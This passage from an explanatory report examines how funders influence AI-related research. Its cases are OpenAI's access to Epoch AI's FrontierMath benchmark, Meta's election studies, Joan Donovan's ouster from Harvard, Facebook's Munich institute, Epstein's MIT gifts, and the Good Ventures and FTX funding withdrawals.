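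These results also concern models that came out long after o3. According to Montti, who covered the dispute for *Search Engine Journal*, Glazer had promised to test o3 itself with OpenAI having "zero prior exposure to the holdout problems". But under the arrangement Epoch then described, OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 holdout problems but not the solutions. A company can learn a good deal from a problem's statement, for example by paying a mathematician to solve it. So the test would have been as strict as Glazer promised only if Epoch had run it before handing over the statements.

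There is no good evidence that OpenAI inflated o3's score by using the solutions, and the tests of later models are modest evidence that it did not. But the public had no way to check the score when OpenAI announced it.

### Were the contributors wronged?

The complaint about contributors does not depend on the score. According to a critic's post cited by The Decoder, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. A mathematician willing to help an independent nonprofit measure AI might not have wanted to give OpenAI a tool for improving it, but could not make that choice without knowing who would receive the problems.

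The contract stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly, but it did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of them this, though not systematically and without naming the company. Epoch acknowledged that many did not know and that it should have been more open with them. Besiroglu also said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

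OpenAI shares the responsibility because it had the right to withhold permission and did so for at least six weeks. Its reasons are not public. It may have wanted o3's score to look more independent than it was, or simply to avoid revealing that it would soon have a strong mathematics model, and the timing is consistent with either motive.

Epoch said it would contact the contributors individually. It also changed its policy so that contributors to future projects can find out about industry funding and data access before they take part, and the public learns of both. This is stricter than many journals' disclosure rules, which apply only once a paper exists. Epoch could not now sign a contract like the one with OpenAI without breaking its own policy.

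### Was the benchmark independent?

Epoch could test any model and publish the result, which is the independence that matters most for reporting scores. It has often published results favourable to OpenAI's competitors. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led a corrected version of the benchmark, with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

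OpenAI could run most of the test as often as it liked while developing a model, and see exactly which answers were wrong. Other companies could not do this and had to wait for Epoch to test their models. This advantage would be unfair even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, and readers who thought the problems were private could not take it into account.

OpenAI's ownership also limited who could check the problems for mistakes. In 2026, a review using AI, followed by human checks, found errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose for models from every company and the rankings stayed similar, so the errors do not seem to have favoured OpenAI. Outside mathematicians might have found the errors sooner if Epoch had been free to show them the problems.

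The corrected FrontierMath benchmark has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. Epoch AI runs its own tests and states OpenAI's role on the results page. Epoch's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI in 2026, auditing FrontierMath's data, and for Google DeepMind, testing DeepMind's mathematics system on the benchmark. Donors supply most of Epoch's budget, and Coefficient Giving has helped pay for improvements to FrontierMath.

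Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids several of the old difficulties. No mathematician has solved its problems, so no company can obtain the solutions in advance. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot, but Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells access to the programs that check proposed answers. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI promises buyers the same terms and gives none exclusive access. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three have the right to publish the solution jointly.

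When the full version launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI therefore still had access that its competitors lacked, but this time they could buy it too, and the arrangement was public.

No contract with Epoch stops OpenAI from presenting scores as it likes in its own announcements. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had solved 97.6% of Tier 4. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI also changed its score for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% within hours and later to 83%. The tier has only 41 unpublished problems, so the three Fable scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of each model's performance, and some of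 its changes on other tests favoured Anthropic. Because Epoch kept the right to publish its own results, readers can compare them with OpenAI's figures.

### The 2020 election studies

The academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta had the opposite arrangement to Epoch's. Meta's involvement was public, and the contract gave the academics strong rights over what they published. The arrangement's weakness was that Meta controlled the data.

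Meta paid for the research, but the outside academics took no money from the company. According to their published papers, the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication of any result. The lead authors also registered their plans before they had any data, which made it harder for anyone to drop an unwelcome result later. As written, these terms are better than those of most sponsored research.

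Meta kept the raw user data, and its employees ran much of the analysis. There were good reasons for this, since the data included the private behaviour of millions of people. But the academics had to rely on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how the company's systems produced it.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur and published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project should not be a model for future work with companies, and called its independence "independence by permission". He said Meta influenced which studies the team finished first by how it presented workload choices. He also thought that outside researchers could not ask about parts of Meta's systems they did not know existed, and that Meta had little incentive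 to tell them.

The academics defend their work by pointing to the rights in their contract and letting others check it. They deposited data with users' identities removed at the University of Michigan, where other researchers can apply to use it. They also stood by their findings in the later dispute over Meta's temporary election measures.

This is a good answer to the charge that Meta suppressed or rewrote results, but Wagner did not make that charge, and it is a weaker answer to his actual criticism. A right to publish every result does not help with an experiment that nobody outside Meta knew enough to propose, and researchers can use archived data to check only the experiments that took place. A stronger contract would have given the academics a full description of Meta's data before they chose their questions, and required Meta to report every change to its algorithm during the study.

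## Large gifts and disputed decisions at universities

A large gift can affect decisions that its terms don't mention and the donor never asked for. This influence is harder to document than influence written into a contract. Suppose the founder of a company pledges money for a new science institute while a researcher elsewhere in the university is preparing a study that criticises the company. The founder may not know about the study, but the dean who decides whether to renew the contracts of the researcher's staff knows who is paying for the institute and may take it into account.

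Even an honest dean may hesitate over a study that could offend a major donor. If the dean sees even a 1% chance that the study will cost the university a $500 million gift, the expected loss is $5 million, more than most research projects cost. The researcher's colleagues can do the same calculation and censor themselves because they expect the dean to worry, although the dean is only guessing what the donor would think. Everyone involved can truthfully deny having heard from the donor, who might not have minded the study.

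Disputed decisions are hard to investigate. A dean who wants to end a project can usually find an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of money or a rule about who may lead research, and that reason is often the true one.

### Joan Donovan's project at Harvard

Joan Donovan, a sociologist who studies how people spread false information online, accuses Harvard of closing her project to please donors connected to Facebook. Harvard's public policy school, the Kennedy School, hired her in 2018 to run the Technology and Social Change project at its Shorenstein Center. She says she raised $12 million for the project. The centre made her its research director in 2020, but she remained on the staff rather than the faculty.

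In autumn 2021 Donovan obtained internal Facebook documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. They described harm that the company's products caused, and Donovan wanted to put them in a public archive. On 16 October she asked Latanya Sweeney, a Kennedy School professor, to work on the archive with her.

On 29 October Donovan spoke by video to the Dean's Council, a group of the school's donors. Elliot Schrage, a council member and formerly Facebook's head of communications and policy, challenged what she said. Ten days later the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, emailed her questions about her research. On 7 December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, pledged $500 million to Harvard for an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence. By then Facebook had renamed itself Meta.

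Elmendorf told Donovan on 24 August 2022 that her project would have to close by June 2024. She says that he also barred her from raising money, starting projects or hiring anyone except replacements, and that in January 2023 the school stopped her from hosting public events. Harvard ended the project and her job on 31 August 2023, ten months before the original deadline. She moved to Boston University, and the archive opened to the public in October without her.

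The fullest version of Donovan's case is *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023), a complaint by Whistleblower Aid, the legal nonprofit that represents her. It alleges that the school's leaders tried to diminish her work to protect valuable donors with ties to Meta. It contains no message in which a donor asks for this. Donovan told the press that the outcome was the same whether Meta pressed Elmendorf or he realised that donors would be upset, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Joan Donovan speaks out about Meta and her ouster from Harvard* (2023). That may be true for her, but a university that wants to prevent another such case needs to know which happened, because a rule against donors making demands would not stop a dean from anticipating them.

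Harvard denies both versions. Harvard Kennedy School's *HKS media statement* calls Donovan's allegations of donor interference false and says that faculty members must lead all the school's research projects. According to the school, the project's original faculty leader had left and it could not find another with the time and interest, so it gave the project more than a year to wind down. The school also says that it did not fire Donovan but offered her a part-time teaching post, and that most of her team stayed in new roles.

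The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it "had no involvement in Dr. Donovan's departure", according to The Washington Post's *Ousted propaganda scholar Joan Donovan accuses Harvard of bowing to Meta* (2023). Meta, Schrage and Sheryl Sandberg declined to comment. Sandberg is Facebook's former chief operating officer, and her friendship with Elmendorf is part of the complaint.

### From the donor meeting to the dean's questions

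A recording of the donor meeting conflicts with Donovan's account of it. In a sworn declaration, she said that Schrage "monopolized the discussion" and kept speaking angrily until another member had to raise her voice to calm him. Stephanie Lee, who investigated the case for the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2024, watched the recording, which the Kennedy School shared with her. HotAir's *Leading misinformation expert accused of misinformation* (2024), a critical post on a conservative commentary site, quotes Lee's findings at length. In the recording, Schrage said he disagreed with much of the analysis, asked several questions and finished in three minutes, without mentioning the leaked documents. Donovan answered without interruption for five and a half minutes, and Schrage did not speak again. Her lawyer suggested that someone might have edited the recording, but there is no evidence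 of this.

Still, the exchange was probably not friendly. Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* (2023), published ten months before the complaint became public, reported that two people who attended said Schrage had aggressively challenged the premise of her work. Donovan told colleagues by email on 8 November 2021 that Schrage had been "very angry" with her. She seems to have exaggerated a real disagreement, and to have believed from the start that it was serious.

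The link between this meeting and the dean's questions is the best documented in the case, because Elmendorf wrote it down. He said in an email that he wanted to focus on issues drawn from "the questions raised by the Dean's Council" and from his own reading. He asked how she defined misinformation, which Schrage had also asked, and how anyone could respond to it without an "independent arbiter of truth". He added that someone had pointed out to him how little the school's misinformation journal had published about Facebook.

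A meeting with donors led a dean to examine a researcher's work. That is funder influence in the broad sense, but it isn't evidence of pressure. Donovan took the dean's use of the word "arbiter" as a sign that Facebook was briefing him, because the company often said it did not want to be an arbiter of truth. The phrase is common in arguments about free speech, though, and any dean might ask the same questions about this subject.

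He also seems to have listened to some of the answers. After a meeting in January 2022, which Donovan found hostile, he asked through Sweeney for a fuller description of the project's methods. Donovan added one to its website and heard nothing more about it. Seven months later, he told her that the project would close. The email shows how the scrutiny began, but not why he decided to close the project.

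### The $500 million pledge and the dean's friends

The pledge attracted most of the headlines, but the evidence connecting it to Donovan is mainly its timing. The Kennedy School says it received none of the money, which went to the wider university. Donovan believes the gift was already being prepared before she spoke to the donors, so her talk cannot have prompted it. Elmendorf told Lee that the gift "played no role whatsoever", and Lee found that Donovan had no theory of how it might have affected her position at the school.

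One episode in Donovan's own complaint also counts against this explanation. In August 2022, eight months after the pledge, Harvard's president invited her to speak to the university's Global Advisory Council. At the event in October, a billionaire donor interviewed her in front of about 100 influential guests. A university trying to keep her away from rich supporters is unlikely to have arranged this. The episode is weaker evidence about Elmendorf, who had not issued the invitation.

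Elmendorf's ties to Sandberg and Schrage were closer than his connection to the pledge. Semafor reports, citing a school document, that Sandberg gave the Kennedy School more than $5 million between 2012 and 2018. Elmendorf had been her undergraduate adviser and remained a friend. He attended her wedding on 20 August 2022, four days before he told Donovan that he was closing her project. Schrage sat on a council of donors that the Kennedy School relied on.

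These ties arguably gave Elmendorf a conflict of interest in decisions about research on Facebook. Another official could have made the decision about Donovan, or at least reviewed it. But Kennedy School officials say that Elmendorf and Sandberg never discussed Donovan, and nobody has produced evidence that they did, so only the timing suggests that the ties influenced his decision.

### Does the faculty rule explain the decision?

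Harvard's stated reason has some support. Nancy Gibbs, the centre's director, had formally sponsored the project since 2019, but a Harvard official told Semafor that she was "not really leading that project intellectually" and only signed the paperwork. In an interview reported in *Misinformation Expert Joan Donovan Calls for Investigation Into HKS* (Montgomery, 2023), Elmendorf said that the school employs a couple of hundred research staff and that academic freedom leaves it to faculty members to choose projects, seek money and decide when results are ready to publish.

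However, the dean could explicitly allow someone outside the faculty to lead a project, so the rule did not force Elmendorf to close this one. Donovan says that such exceptions were routine and that she had one. She also told Bajak (2023), in *Disinformation scholar accuses Harvard of muzzling her work related to Facebook*, that she had not known of any search for a new leader. Sweeney, a professor, was already the project's co-principal investigator, although that title may have meant little more than permission to manage grants.

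The rule does not explain the limits on publicity well. In an email of 6 January 2023, which Semafor saw, Elmendorf referred to "my earlier decision about not raising the profile of your projects". Donovan says he had told her in August that he could have ignored a smaller team but she had become too prominent. A dean might not want a project that is closing to attract new supporters. Even so, the email contradicts, or at least casts serious doubt on, Harvard officials' claim that her prominence had nothing to do with the decision.

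Donovan's prominence may also have troubled the dean, Elmendorf, for reasons unrelated to Facebook. According to the complaint, Gibbs became angry with Donovan in June 2022 and accused her of having "raised a center in the middle of Shorenstein". Shorenstein's journal had also retracted a paper about a Black American advocacy group, which sued the school in the summer of 2022. Donovan says she had no part in publishing the paper, but some of its author's allies blamed her for the retraction. Elmendorf was cautious about other political controversies too. He blocked a fellowship for the human rights advocate Kenneth Roth, then reversed the decision in January 2023. Roth believed he had been blocked because of his criticism of Israel.

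On the public evidence, Donovan's prominence probably contributed to the end of her project, and the faculty rule gave the dean a legitimate way to end it. Whether donors contributed is unproven. Harvard could do a lot to settle the question by releasing Elmendorf's correspondence with Schrage and Sandberg from October 2021 to August 2022, and a list of the school's other staff-led projects with what happened to each. If the school usually allowed exceptions and refused one here, its explanation would look much weaker, but Donovan's explanation would look much weaker if the school closed similar projects on uncontroversial subjects.

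### Colleagues who expected trouble

The complaint contains better evidence that researchers anticipated a reaction. On the day of the dean's email in November 2021, Donovan warned her colleagues that it would "bring the heat". Sweeney suggested removing the names of the groups involved, or at least the name of Donovan's group, from the archive's website. "No reason to put a target on the project", she wrote, explaining that Facebook could otherwise claim bias before the work had begun. In April 2022 Sweeney drafted a note for Elmendorf to adapt for Schrage and Sandberg, arguing that Facebook might benefit more than anyone from the archive. Donovan does not know whether Sweeney sent it. Notes from a meeting that August record a worry that Schrage might upset the dean.

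These messages show that people at the Kennedy School thought about how former Facebook executives would react and planned accordingly. They are better evidence than Donovan's later recollections because they were not written for a complaint. But Sweeney's stated purpose in the first message was to protect the archive from attack, which is different from protecting a donor. She told Montgomery that the complaint was full of "inaccuracies and falsehoods" and that Meta had no influence over the archive or any of her work.

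The handling of the archive mostly supports her. Her team let Meta review it before publication and suggest redactions. Meta asked for more than 800, and the team made about 160, according to Bajak, nearly all to remove the names of junior employees or people outside the company. The archive holds roughly 20,000 images. Donovan says it is less ambitious and less open than she had planned. She also objects to its published history, which says the documents arrived in an anonymous drop and does not credit her with obtaining them. These are real grievances about scope and credit, but a university that wanted to suppress the documents would not have published them.

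Donovan's own project fared much worse. She says nine full-time employees left and that she published no academic papers after January 2023 because she feared that publicity would bring retaliation against her team. If that was the reason, she censored herself in response to the dean, whatever his motive. The project's planned research on the 2024 election did not happen at Harvard.

Donovan tried to move the project to the Berkman Klein Center, also at Harvard. According to Donovan, its executive director said she lacked the "political capital" to accept someone Elmendorf had targeted. If that account is accurate, one dean's disapproval was enough to deter another part of the university, with no donor involved.

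Donovan's own donors could not save the project either. One had given $5 million specifically for it, and about $3.1 million remained when the dean announced the closure. The gift agreement left all research decisions to the school. Donovan says Elmendorf refused to consider returning the money, but the school denies misusing any of it. She was easier to remove because she was a staff member. She says Elmendorf told her she did not have academic freedom and added, "I want to remind you that you're staff here." Harvard officials confirmed that view to the *Post*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, objected that someone who does prominent academic work should have the same protection as other academics. That protection would help against threats from either a donor or a cautious dean.

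No official body is publicly known to have ruled on the complaint. In December 2023 the Massachusetts attorney general's office said it was reviewing the filing, and the federal Education Department declined to comment. Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder* quotes Donovan's objection that the dean could have appointed anyone to lead the project. An investigator would most need to examine that point. Donovan also said she was filing a wrongful-termination action.

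Lee's reporting damaged Donovan's credibility on other points as well. For example, Donovan had claimed that a personnel investigation found a centre official guilty of "unprofessional conduct", which Harvard said was inaccurate. When Lee confronted her, Donovan stood by her declaration and said, "I didn't make up anything." Her errors are a good reason to discount the parts of the story that rest on her word alone, but they don't make Elmendorf's emails less informative.

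### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook announced that it would give $7.5 million over five years to help create an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at the university, became its director. Critics asked how the institute could study the ethics of AI impartially when its founding donor was one of the companies that most needed scrutiny.

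German press reports later said that, under the agreement, Facebook would pay in yearly instalments and could stop paying, and that the university needed Facebook's consent to replace Lütge as director. Yearly payments give any institution a reason to keep its funder content, but the consent requirement went further by giving Facebook a say in who would be the next director.

The university replied that the institute was academically independent. Facebook set no research topics and had no claim on the results, which the institute would publish. This answers the charge that Facebook could censor a study, and there is no publicly known example of it doing so. The concern about leadership remains, because a funder who is content with the director may never need to interfere with a study.

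Grant terms that depend on a named person are not unusual, and they can protect researchers. One of Donovan's grants, for $830,000, named her as a key person. If she left and Harvard could not find a replacement who satisfied the funder, the funder could withhold the rest of the money. That clause gave Harvard a reason to keep her. The Munich term worked similarly, except that Facebook, the funder, was a likely subject of the research. The university could have kept the money and removed much of the suspicion by publishing the agreement from the start and appointing the director without Facebook's consent.

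### Jeffrey Epstein and the MIT Media Lab

Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were much smaller, and he had no AI products to protect. Epstein was a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. After his arrest on federal sex-trafficking charges in 2019, MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate his donations, and the firm's report came out in January 2020.

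The investigators counted ten gifts from Epstein between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000. The first was $100,000 in 2002 to support the work of Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. The other nine came after Epstein's conviction and provided $525,000 to the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary technology laboratory, and $225,000 to Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering.

Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, had cultivated Epstein as a donor. In 2013, three MIT vice-presidents learned of Epstein's gifts and of his conviction. MIT had no policy on controversial donors, so they informally agreed that the lab could keep accepting his money if the gifts were small and MIT recorded them as anonymous. The investigators found that the agreement broke no rule but called it a serious error of judgment. They also found that MIT's president, Rafael Reif, had no role in approving the gifts.

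The vice-presidents wanted anonymity partly so that Epstein could not use MIT to repair his reputation. For the years it lasted, the arrangement also protected MIT from criticism and kept most students and faculty members from objecting to the gifts, because they did not know about them. Public disclosure would have forced the university to defend accepting the gifts or stop.

Some of Epstein's donations to the MIT Media Lab supported Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, so Epstein had at least a small effect on which AI research took place. The investigation did not find that Epstein had altered anyone's results, and it focused mainly on whether MIT should have taken his money.

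Ito resigned in September 2019. MIT promised to donate as much as it had received from Epstein to charity for survivors of sexual abuse. It then wrote principles for accepting gifts and set up a committee to review the difficult ones, so that a few administrators could no longer decide those cases informally.

### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Who decided | What people wrote down | Whether the research changed |
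|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Elmendorf made the final decision to close the project | The dean's questions after the donor meeting, his limit on publicity and colleagues' plans to avoid trouble, but no known demand from a donor | The project ended, but Harvard published the Facebook archive |
| Munich | The university accepted the gift, and Facebook reportedly had to agree to any new director | An agreement that the university did not publish at first | The gift created an institute, with no publicly known change to a finding |
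| MIT | Ito sought the gifts and three vice-presidents allowed them | Emails and gift records, but no policy on controversial donors | The money supported chosen researchers, with no finding that Epstein altered results |

Harvard is the only case in which an existing line of research stopped, and it also has the weakest evidence of what the donors wanted. Facebook's power in Munich is documented in the agreement, which gave the company a formal say over the institute's leadership, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the timing of a gift or a dean's wording.

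The three universities would also have needed different safeguards. At MIT, a written policy and a named donor would probably have stopped the gifts or started the argument several years earlier. Publishing the Munich agreement would have let outsiders judge its terms before the institute opened. Neither measure would have helped much at Harvard, where the $500 million pledge and the donors' council were publicly known. Harvard would have needed a decision-maker without ties to Facebook who had to give written reasons for closing the project and limiting its publicity.

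## What happens when a philanthropic funder withdraws

Harvard could have lost any one of the donors in the Donovan dispute and carried on much as before. But many nonprofit organisations that study AI are small and rely heavily on one funder, so losing that funder would disrupt their work much more.

Suppose a nonprofit raises and spends $2 million a year and has $1 million in reserve. If a funder who provides 80% of its income leaves, the nonprofit is short by $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, and the reserve lasts 7.5 months. If the funder provides only 30%, the shortfall is $50,000 a month and the reserve lasts 20 months.

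A period of 7.5 months is barely enough time to replace a funder. A large grantmaker may take six months to answer an application, and employees may start looking for other jobs as soon as they hear the news. Cutting costs would help, but the nonprofit would have to cut its spending by 80% to match its remaining income. A nonprofit that lost 30% of its income could probably survive with a smaller staff.

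The first nonprofit's director is afraid of losing the grant, so a commitment to withdraw gradually would help more than a promise not to interfere, which would offer little reassurance. If the 80% funder made a final payment of $800,000, enough to cover its share for six months, the nonprofit's money would last 13.5 months from the announcement.

### Good Ventures leaves several areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work that it had supported on the advice of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures said the cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that it had expanded quickly, that every new field took up its leaders' time, and that this had "stretched us too thin". It wanted to concentrate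 on work that its leaders believed in more strongly and had time to engage with, and by default it would not enter new fields.

The foundation had already told the affected grantees about the decision. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also said the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the statement on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In his post, *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), he apologised for the "negative surprise" to grantees and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He also wrote that his staff had wanted to explore the moral status of digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could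 have interests that matter for their own sake, but that Good Ventures would not fund this work.

The 5% figure measures the effect on Good Ventures, but a grant that is tiny for the foundation can be most of a small organisation's budget. The announcement did not list the areas losing funding, so outsiders could not work out how many organisations would lose most of their budget. One forum participant's unofficial list included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds. Others reported losses in AI safety.

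### Lightcone's lost funding

One of those reports came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone operates LessWrong, a website for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. Habryka described Lightcone's finances in a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*.

According to Habryka, Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support in two steps. In 2023, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told Lightcone it would fund only LessWrong. Habryka thought this was partly reasonable, because another donor was better placed to fund some of the other projects. Then Good Ventures decided to reject any recommendation to fund Lightcone, including for LessWrong. He says the exclusion covered organisations that did almost any "rationality community building" (bringing together people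 who want to reason better), even as a small part of their work.

Lightcone's budget had already fallen from $8 million a year to $3 million, largely because of changes that began in 2023. When Habryka wrote the appeal, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending.

Habryka also says most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff thought LessWrong was well worth funding. He was asking readers for money, so he had a reason to say this. But he also published results from a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people whose work it valued what had helped them. By its measure, LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and only one of the five organisations listed did better. The survey was four years old when he cited it, and it probably favoured organisations that were popular in Open Philanthropy's own circle.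 Still, the results make it less likely that Lightcone lost its funding because Open Philanthropy thought its work was poor.

On the forum, Habryka described the new policy as closer to a "blacklist" than a narrowing of priorities, because Good Ventures still funded AI safety, the field Lightcone worked in. Such a policy can change what organisations do without anyone making a demand. Suppose a group gets 60% of its income from a foundation and spends 10% of its budget on an activity the foundation has ruled out. The group can protect that income by dropping the activity, and its board is likely to think of this without prompting. Habryka also found the boundaries of the exclusion confusing. Groups that cannot tell what is excluded may give up work the foundation would have accepted.

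### The "chilling effect"

The forum discussion is unusual because a major donor appears to have spent hours arguing with his critics in public. According to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode in which Habryka criticises Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz has deleted his account and his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some by other people. This makes it harder to tell who wrote what, but the main replies to Habryka are very probably by Moskovitz, because their writer describes Good Ventures' decisions as his own and other participants call him Dustin.

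In one of these replies, the writer accepts that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and adds that he had not wanted this and would try to reduce it. This is a striking admission from a funder, but he says he is relying on Habryka's impression of what other people felt, so the admission does not independently confirm that impression.

The people in question also seem to have been Open Philanthropy's staff, not its grantees. That would still matter to grantees, because staff who expect a donor to say no may stop proposing certain grants without the applicants ever learning why. Habryka describes something similar in the podcast. He says a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to take part in the podcast but sent a written response,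 and the hosts call the episode one-sided.

### The donor's reasons

Nobody has a right to a philanthropist's money. One forum participant pointed out that almost everyone on Earth gave less to the participant's favourite causes than Moskovitz did, both before and after the announcement. In replies attributed to Moskovitz, the writer said he wanted control over his own grants and was tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to let it decide for him, and had tried to remove individual problem grants before concluding that only "broad strokes" would work. He accepted that this meant giving up some valuable projects.

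Habryka's main explanation is that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. The writer of the replies agreed at first with a comment along these lines, then withdrew his agreement because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He said that reputation was one concern, but that he also had limited energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. For example, he was not convinced that helping insects was a better use of resources than helping chickens or pigs. The sums were small, but he had been thinking about the question for a long time, and small areas like it were multiplying.

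When listeners discussed *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* online, some objected that Habryka's explanation was too simple. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had disputed particular misreadings but confirmed the general picture. Moskovitz's own replies support a position between the two. He repeatedly mentions responsibility and time as separate concerns, but he spent much of that time defending grants to other people, which a donor who did not care about reputation could have skipped.

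Several participants suggested that Good Ventures could give another organisation a large endowment and let it choose the grants. The writer had proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He said that many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for him. His foundation had funded a group for unrelated work in 2019, and the group later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this changed few minds.

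The example is a good reason for a donor to avoid grants that he doesn't believe in. It is a weaker objection to endowments, because an endowment would give grantees some security even if it did nothing for the donor's reputation. The writer seemed to accept this, and said he might reconsider endowments if the field could not attract more funders.

### Notice and openness

Donors are free to stop giving, but one participant argued that a funder whose earlier grants had shaped a field should give grantees time to adjust. The participant compared this to American rules that require more notice for mass layoffs. Hundreds of workers dismissed from a factory all look for similar jobs in the same town at once. Grantees who lose their field's main funder are in a similar position, because they all apply to the same few remaining donors, and each is likely to need longer than usual to replace the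 money.

Other participants wanted Good Ventures to publish the list of areas it was leaving, so that other donors could see where money was most needed and prospective founders could avoid a field that had just lost its largest funder. The writer of the replies refused to give details, because he expected critics to use anything he disclosed to attack him further.

His worry was reasonable, since much of the discussion consisted of people disputing his choices. But secrecy shifted the burden from one well-protected foundation to many small organisations, which had to guess whether they still qualified. Good Ventures could have publicly named the areas without explaining or defending each decision. This would have attracted some criticism, though probably less than a full account of its reasons.

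### The reversal in October 2025

Good Ventures also did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of AI policy work by right-of-centre groups. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended such groups to other donors and said that good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka doubted that claim because he thought the staff rarely met the people who could do the work.

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, along with a few smaller areas, case by case. He did not give a reason for the change, and he played down its importance because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and could often find money elsewhere.

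The reversal was only partial. The next day, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) still cited some conservative groups as an example of organisations that might not suit Good Ventures. It gave a practical reason for such groups to seek other funders: policy organisations gain credibility from funders who share their politics, so a right-of-centre group benefits from right-of-centre donors. If so, a grant from Good Ventures could make a conservative group less persuasive to the people it most wants to reach.

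A little over 15 months passed between the exit and the reversal. With the reserve in the earlier example, a nonprofit that lost 80% of its income in June 2024 would have run out of money in early 2025. One that lost 30% would still have had several months' money left when Good Ventures changed its mind. A foundation that reverses its decision cannot easily bring back an organisation that has closed and lost its staff.

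In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a programme expected to distribute $20 million in grants that year. Moskovitz is one of its first funders, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The money is for other organisations, so it does not show that Good Ventures has resumed supporting Lightcone itself.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Good Ventures' grantees lost future income but could keep the money they had already received. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, could not be sure of keeping theirs. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and those who manage a bankrupt company's remaining assets can try to recover money it gave away before it failed.

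Lightcone returned about half of the grant money it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% of the money on legal fees, so it kept about 35%. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka says he spent most of his energy in 2023 on the legal defence.

Such a claim can close a nonprofit that could have survived losing the funding. Suppose the nonprofit with the $1 million reserve had received 30% of its income from FTX for one year, or $600,000, and had spent it all. If its costs were the same share of its grant as Lightcone's, it would owe $390,000, and its reserve would last about 12 months instead of 20. If FTX had provided 80% of its income, it would owe $1.04 million, more than its reserve. Lightcone's costs came from one settlement, so other grantees may have paid more, less or nothing.

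The collapse also reduced what Lightcone could expect from another funder. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Until he had recovered $1.29 million, he expected to pay only half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone. In a rough calculation, Habryka assumed that the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each provided a third of Lightcone's money. With the first two gone and the third giving half as much, Lightcone could count on about a sixth of its 2022 funding.

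Each departure also made the remaining funders more powerful. An organisation with three equal funders depends on each for a third of its income. If one leaves, that share rises to half, and if a second leaves, the last funder provides all of it. Gifts of $1 million each from the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb in 2023 helped Lightcone avoid this.

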